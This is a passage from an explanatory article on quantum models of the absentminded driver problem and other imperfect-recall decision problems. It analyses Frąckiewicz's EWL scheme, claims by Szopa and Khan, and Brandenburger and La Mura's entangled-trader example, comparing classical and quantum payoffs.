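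This result doesn't depend much on how he forms his beliefs, because obeying is better as long as he is less than 3/4 sure that he is at the first exit. In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) defends a different rule, in which the driver keeps the original odds of a one-stop and a two-stop trip and splits the probability of the two-stop trip equally between its stops. On arrival, he gives probability 1/2 to being on a one-stop trip and 1/4 to each stop of a two-stop trip. Seeing EXIT rules out the first stop of the two-stop trip, which leaves him 2/3 sure that he is at the first exit. Obeying is then worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, which is still more than 1.

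These comparisons follow Aumann, Hart and Perry in assuming that the driver decides only what to do at the exit in front of him. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a stronger test, in which he may change his rule for the rest of the trip, and the singlet plan fails it. After seeing EXIT, he could decide to do the opposite of every signal from then on. If he is at the first exit, he will continue, see CONTINUE at the second and leave there for home. If he is at the second, he will continue to the motel. His expected payoff from switching is 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 1 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 he gets by obeying, so even with correlated signals he has the old puzzle's reason to change his plan on the road. It is doubtful that he could carry out the switch, though, because a driver who remembered making it would know that he had already passed an exit.

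## Later quantum models of imperfect recall

In the 2005 scheme, the driver only measures a qubit at each exit. Some later models let him operate on the qubits before measuring them, or use different initial states, and in some of these he can reportedly earn the maximum payoff of 4. Others replace entanglement with weaker kinds of correlation.

### One operation for every qubit

Frąckiewicz bases his version of the problem on the EWL scheme, which Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein devised in 1999 for a quantum version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two qubits start in state |0⟩, and a device entangles them. Each player then operates on one qubit, a second device reverses the entangling step, and a measurement of both qubits determines the payoffs.

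The driver plays both parts, and because he can't tell the exits apart, he has to apply the same operation U, a rotation described by three angles, to both qubits. Frąckiewicz reads 0 as "exit" and 1 as "continue", the reverse of the labels in the 2005 scheme. If the driver leaves both qubits alone, he exits, and if he flips both, he continues. If he varies only one of the three angles, the results match two independent biased coins, so the original problem is a special case of this model.

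The driver can do better with all three angles available. Suppose home is worth λ > 2 and the other payoffs are unchanged. He then earns an expected λ²/(4(λ − 1)) with the best coin and λ/2 with the best U. For λ = 4 these are the familiar 4/3 and 2. The best U produces the state (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, the pair with a plus sign that Kak later described, up to an overall factor that doesn't affect the probabilities.

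Every step acts on the two qubits in the same way, so the equal-marginals condition holds and no U can get the driver home on more than half of his trips.

Frąckiewicz also considers highways with several bad exits, all worth 0, before the one that leads home. With three bad exits and λ = 20, the driver earns about 2.46 with the best coin and 5 with the best U. Swapping any two of the four qubits leaves the final state unchanged, so the four strings with a single "exit" are equally likely. Only one of them takes him home, so his payoff with the best U is 20/4 = 5.

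The results in this scheme are always exchangeable, and 5 is also the most the driver can earn on this highway with exchangeable signals of any kind. The equal-marginals condition would allow 10, but this requires signals that half the time read CONTINUE at the three bad exits and EXIT at the last, and half the time read the reverse.

The table compares the best payoffs for λ = 20. The figures for two bad exits come from applying Frąckiewicz's general formula to that case, which he does not do himself.

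| Bad exits before home | Independent coins | EWL scheme | Exchangeable signals | Equal marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.26 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.28 | 5 | 6.67 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.46 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

With two bad exits, the formula caps the driver's chance of getting home under the EWL scheme at 1/4. Shuffling two CONTINUE cards and one EXIT card and placing one at each of the three exits gives him a better chance, 1/3.

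### The step that undoes the entanglement

The driver has to know at the first exit whether to leave the highway. In the EWL scheme he can't know this, because there are no results until the second device has acted on all the qubits together, and he has to operate on every qubit first. He must therefore drive on to the second exit and rotate the qubit there, even though the measurement may then give "exit" for the first intersection, in which case he should not have reached the second.

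Frąckiewicz correctly notes that a classical strategy also has to specify an action for every decision point, including those the driver may not reach. But a classical strategy only specifies what he would do at the second exit, whereas the EWL scheme requires him to have carried out that action.

The undoing step also lets an operation at one exit change the result at the other. Frąckiewicz's paper shows this with another example, in which an agent takes two actions in turn and forgets the first, though he always knows which of the two he is about to take. Frąckiewicz proves that EWL operations can reproduce the outcome probabilities of every mixed strategy in this problem, which independent choices at the two stages can't do. His proof uses operations on the first qubit only, one of which turns both results from 0 to 1.

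The influence comes from the device that acts on both qubits, since entanglement alone can't transmit it. On the highway, this influence would break the 2005 rule against sending information from one intersection to the other.

A friend of the driver could remove both difficulties by carrying out everything except the final measurement before the trip and leaving one qubit at each exit for the driver to measure when he arrives. This is the 2005 scheme with a plus sign in place of the minus sign, and the EWL devices are now a roundabout way of preparing the pair.

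In *Classical rules in quantum games* (2002), van Enk and Pike had objected more generally that a quantised game has different rules from the original, so solving one does not solve the other. For example, Piccione and Rubinstein's driver decides at each exit whether to leave, whereas the EWL driver chooses a rotation and learns where he has gone only after operating at both exits.

### A payoff of 4

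Frąckiewicz, Rycerz and Szopa (2022), in *Quantum Absentminded Driver Problem Revisited*, report that with a suitable initial state the driver can obtain the maximum possible payoff. Szopa gives formulas for several initial states in the lecture slides *Kwantowa teoria gier w podejmowaniu decyzji* ("Quantum game theory in decision-making"). The payoff reaches λ, or 4 in the original problem, with this one:

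cos(γ/2)|00⟩ + i sin(γ/2)|10⟩

Here i is the square root of −1 and γ is an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. A payoff of 4 is twice the bound that holds when the marginals are equal, so the qubits must violate that condition at some point.

The initial state is a product of two qubits, the first in state cos(γ/2)|0⟩ + i sin(γ/2)|1⟩ and the second in state |0⟩. The qubits are therefore not entangled for any value of γ, and they have the same reduced state only when γ is zero. In that case the driver's choices are equivalent to independent coin flips, which can earn at most 4/3.

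At 90 degrees the first qubit is in the state (|0⟩ + i|1⟩)/√2. A half-turn about the axis through |0⟩ and |1⟩ turns this state into its opposite and leaves |0⟩ unchanged. The model counts a reversed qubit as "continue" and an unchanged one as "exit", so a driver who applies the half-turn at both exits always continues at the first and leaves at the second.

The driver follows the same rule at both exits, but the qubits he applies it to differ. If he measured them for 0 or 1 instead of rotating them, the second would always give 0, while the first would give 0 only half the time. Reading the final results also requires a different detector setting at each exit, but the driver has to use the same setting at both. The payoff rises with γ because the exits become easier to tell apart.

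Szopa concludes instead, in these slides and again in *Quantum game theory and decision optimization*, that the initial state need not be entangled and that "the key issue is the coherence of quantum evolution". Coherence is the definite relation between the parts of a superposition, here the i between |0⟩ and |1⟩. Szopa is right that it matters within the model. If the first qubit lost its coherence, the half-turn would have no effect on it, its result would be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the payoff would drop to 2.

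But if the objects at the two exits may differ, the driver can earn 4 without coherence by always leaving a CONTINUE card at the first exit and an EXIT card at the second. Szopa's slides also cover simulations on IBM's quantum-computing service. Such simulations can check the probabilities of the results, but the rules of the game determine whether the driver may leave different qubits at the two exits.

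### Forgetting the first of two actions

Khan (2025), in *When Recall Fails, Discord Remembers*, also uses separable states but studies a different problem. An agent chooses L or R, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. He earns 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they match. According to Khan, the best behavioural strategy earns 0.5, and a separable pair of qubits raises this to 1.

The first figure is wrong. The agent has forgotten what he did, but he knows whether he is making the first choice or the second, so he can decide in advance to play L first and R second, which earns 1 every time. This is a behavioural strategy with probabilities of 1 and 0. Two fair coins would earn 0.5, but he does not have to use them.

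If the agent were also absent-minded and had to follow one rule at both stages, independent choices could earn him at most 0.5. He would choose L with the same probability p each time, so his actions would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. But such an agent could not use Khan's strategy. It requires measuring the first qubit for 0 or 1 and the second with the detector at right angles, so the agent has to know which stage he is at.

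Khan writes that a classical agent could achieve this coordination only with recall or "precommitment". But planning "L, then R" takes no more commitment than preparing two qubits and deciding in advance how to measure each one.

The second claim is that the qubits succeed because of quantum discord, a kind of correlation that can exist without entanglement. Discord is the pair's mutual information, which measures their total correlation, minus the most that a measurement on one qubit can reveal about the other. Its value can depend on which qubit one measures.

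Khan's pair is an equal mixture of |0⟩|+⟩ and |1⟩|−⟩, where |+⟩ and |−⟩ are the two states that the turned detector can distinguish with certainty. Each qubit alone has one bit of uncertainty, and so does the pair, because only the choice between the two preparations is unknown. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Measuring whether the first qubit is 0 or 1 identifies the second qubit's state, which also gives 1 bit of information, so the discord is zero, as Khan also calculates.

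Khan then measures the second qubit in the 0/1 basis and finds positive discord. But discord is defined using the most informative measurement, and this one reveals nothing about the first qubit, because |+⟩ and |−⟩ both give 0 and 1 with equal probability. The two qubits share one random bit, encoded in a different basis on each, so measuring the second in the |+⟩/|−⟩ basis reveals the first qubit's state completely, and the discord is again zero. The agent makes this same measurement in Khan's strategy.

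*Quantum Coordination without Conditioning under Restricted Information* (Khan, 2026) drops the earlier appeal to discord and uses an equal mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩. The agent takes the first measurement result as the first action and reverses the second result to get the second action. Khan says that this construction "requires no quantum discord" and that classical shared randomness could produce the same distribution.

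The paper is also more careful about what the agent gains. It aims for him to play L then R half the time and R then L the other half, which independent choices cannot achieve. He doesn't need these odds if he is rewarded only for taking different actions, but they would matter if, for example, an opponent were trying to guess his first move.

Khan's general theorem covers any set of actions that depends on a hidden variable s. Each stage has a system prepared with a copy of s, which the agent measures and acts on. Measuring the copy amounts to reading s, and a note in a sealed envelope at each stage would give the agent the same information. Khan still describes this as a quantum advantage, on the grounds that classical agents can't observe s, but the comparison is between agents who have a shared resource and agents who have none.

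Khan leaves open whether separable states could produce distributions that don't fit this pattern, but they can't. A separable state is a mixture of product states, so we can let s label the product state that was prepared. Given s, the results at the different stages are independent. Separable states can therefore produce only the distributions that shared classical randomness can, whatever measurements the agents choose.

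### Where entangled signals beat classical ones

Brandenburger and La Mura prove that classical signals can't raise the best expected payoff in any decision tree where no path passes through the same information set twice, because such signals, like a mixed strategy, only average over definite plans. Their proof requires the signals to be independent of the chance moves in the problem, since otherwise the signals could carry information about those moves. Khan's problem has a tree of this kind. Quantum signals can help in some of these trees if the players have imperfect recall, and the example of two traders shows how.

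Ann and Bob work for the same team, far apart. Each has to sell one asset, which is equally likely to be X, Y or Z, independently of the other's. Each knows only their own asset and has to choose between two markets. If they are selling the same asset, they should use different markets, because competing in one market costs the team M. If they are selling different assets, they should use the same market, which earns the team m, an amount smaller than M. In all other cases the payoff is 0.

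They have no time to consult each other. Brandenburger and La Mura have high-frequency trading in mind, where an exchange typically accepts a new trade every half millisecond. A signal between New York and Shanghai takes about 40 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

Under the best classical plan, Ann goes to market 2 only when she has Z, and Bob goes to market 1 only when he has Z. They never compete, and they are in the same market in four of the nine equally likely cases, so the team earns 4m/9 on average.

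A shared list of instructions can't improve on this. If the traders are never to compete, Bob's list must send every asset to the opposite market from Ann's. When they are selling different assets, they meet only if Ann's list sends those two assets to different markets. Her list divides three assets between two markets, so at least two share a market, and at most two of the three possible pairs are separated. The traders have different assets in 6/9 of cases, so they meet in at most 6/9 × 2/3 = 4/9 of all cases. Risking the penalty doesn't raise the expected payoff when M is greater than m, and choosing at random among several lists only averages their payoffs.

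Each trader now gets one particle of an entangled pair and a detector with three settings, one for each asset. Each measures with the setting for the asset they have to sell, and goes to market 1 or 2 according to the result. If both use the same setting, their results always differ, so they never compete. If they use different settings, their results agree with probability 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the best list. The team earns 6/9 × 3/4 × m = m/2.

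The driver's singlet would work here, with the three settings 120 degrees apart. The traders gain an advantage over classical strategies that he doesn't, because each of them chooses one of three measurements. To match their odds classically, they would need a list with a result for every setting, including the ones they don't use, and no such list gives agreement more than two-thirds of the time without risking the penalty. The driver always uses the same setting, so a pair of cards can replace his qubits. He has no reason to vary it because he has no private information, like a trader's asset, to base the choice on.

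Brandenburger and La Mura also use a construction by the physicist Lucien Hardy to build a tree in which the payoff is at most 0 with classical signals and about 0.023m with an entangled pair, where m is again the prize for successful coordination. They then join this tree to the driver's to get a problem with absent-mindedness in which quantum signals do better than any classical ones, though the extra gain comes from the added tree.
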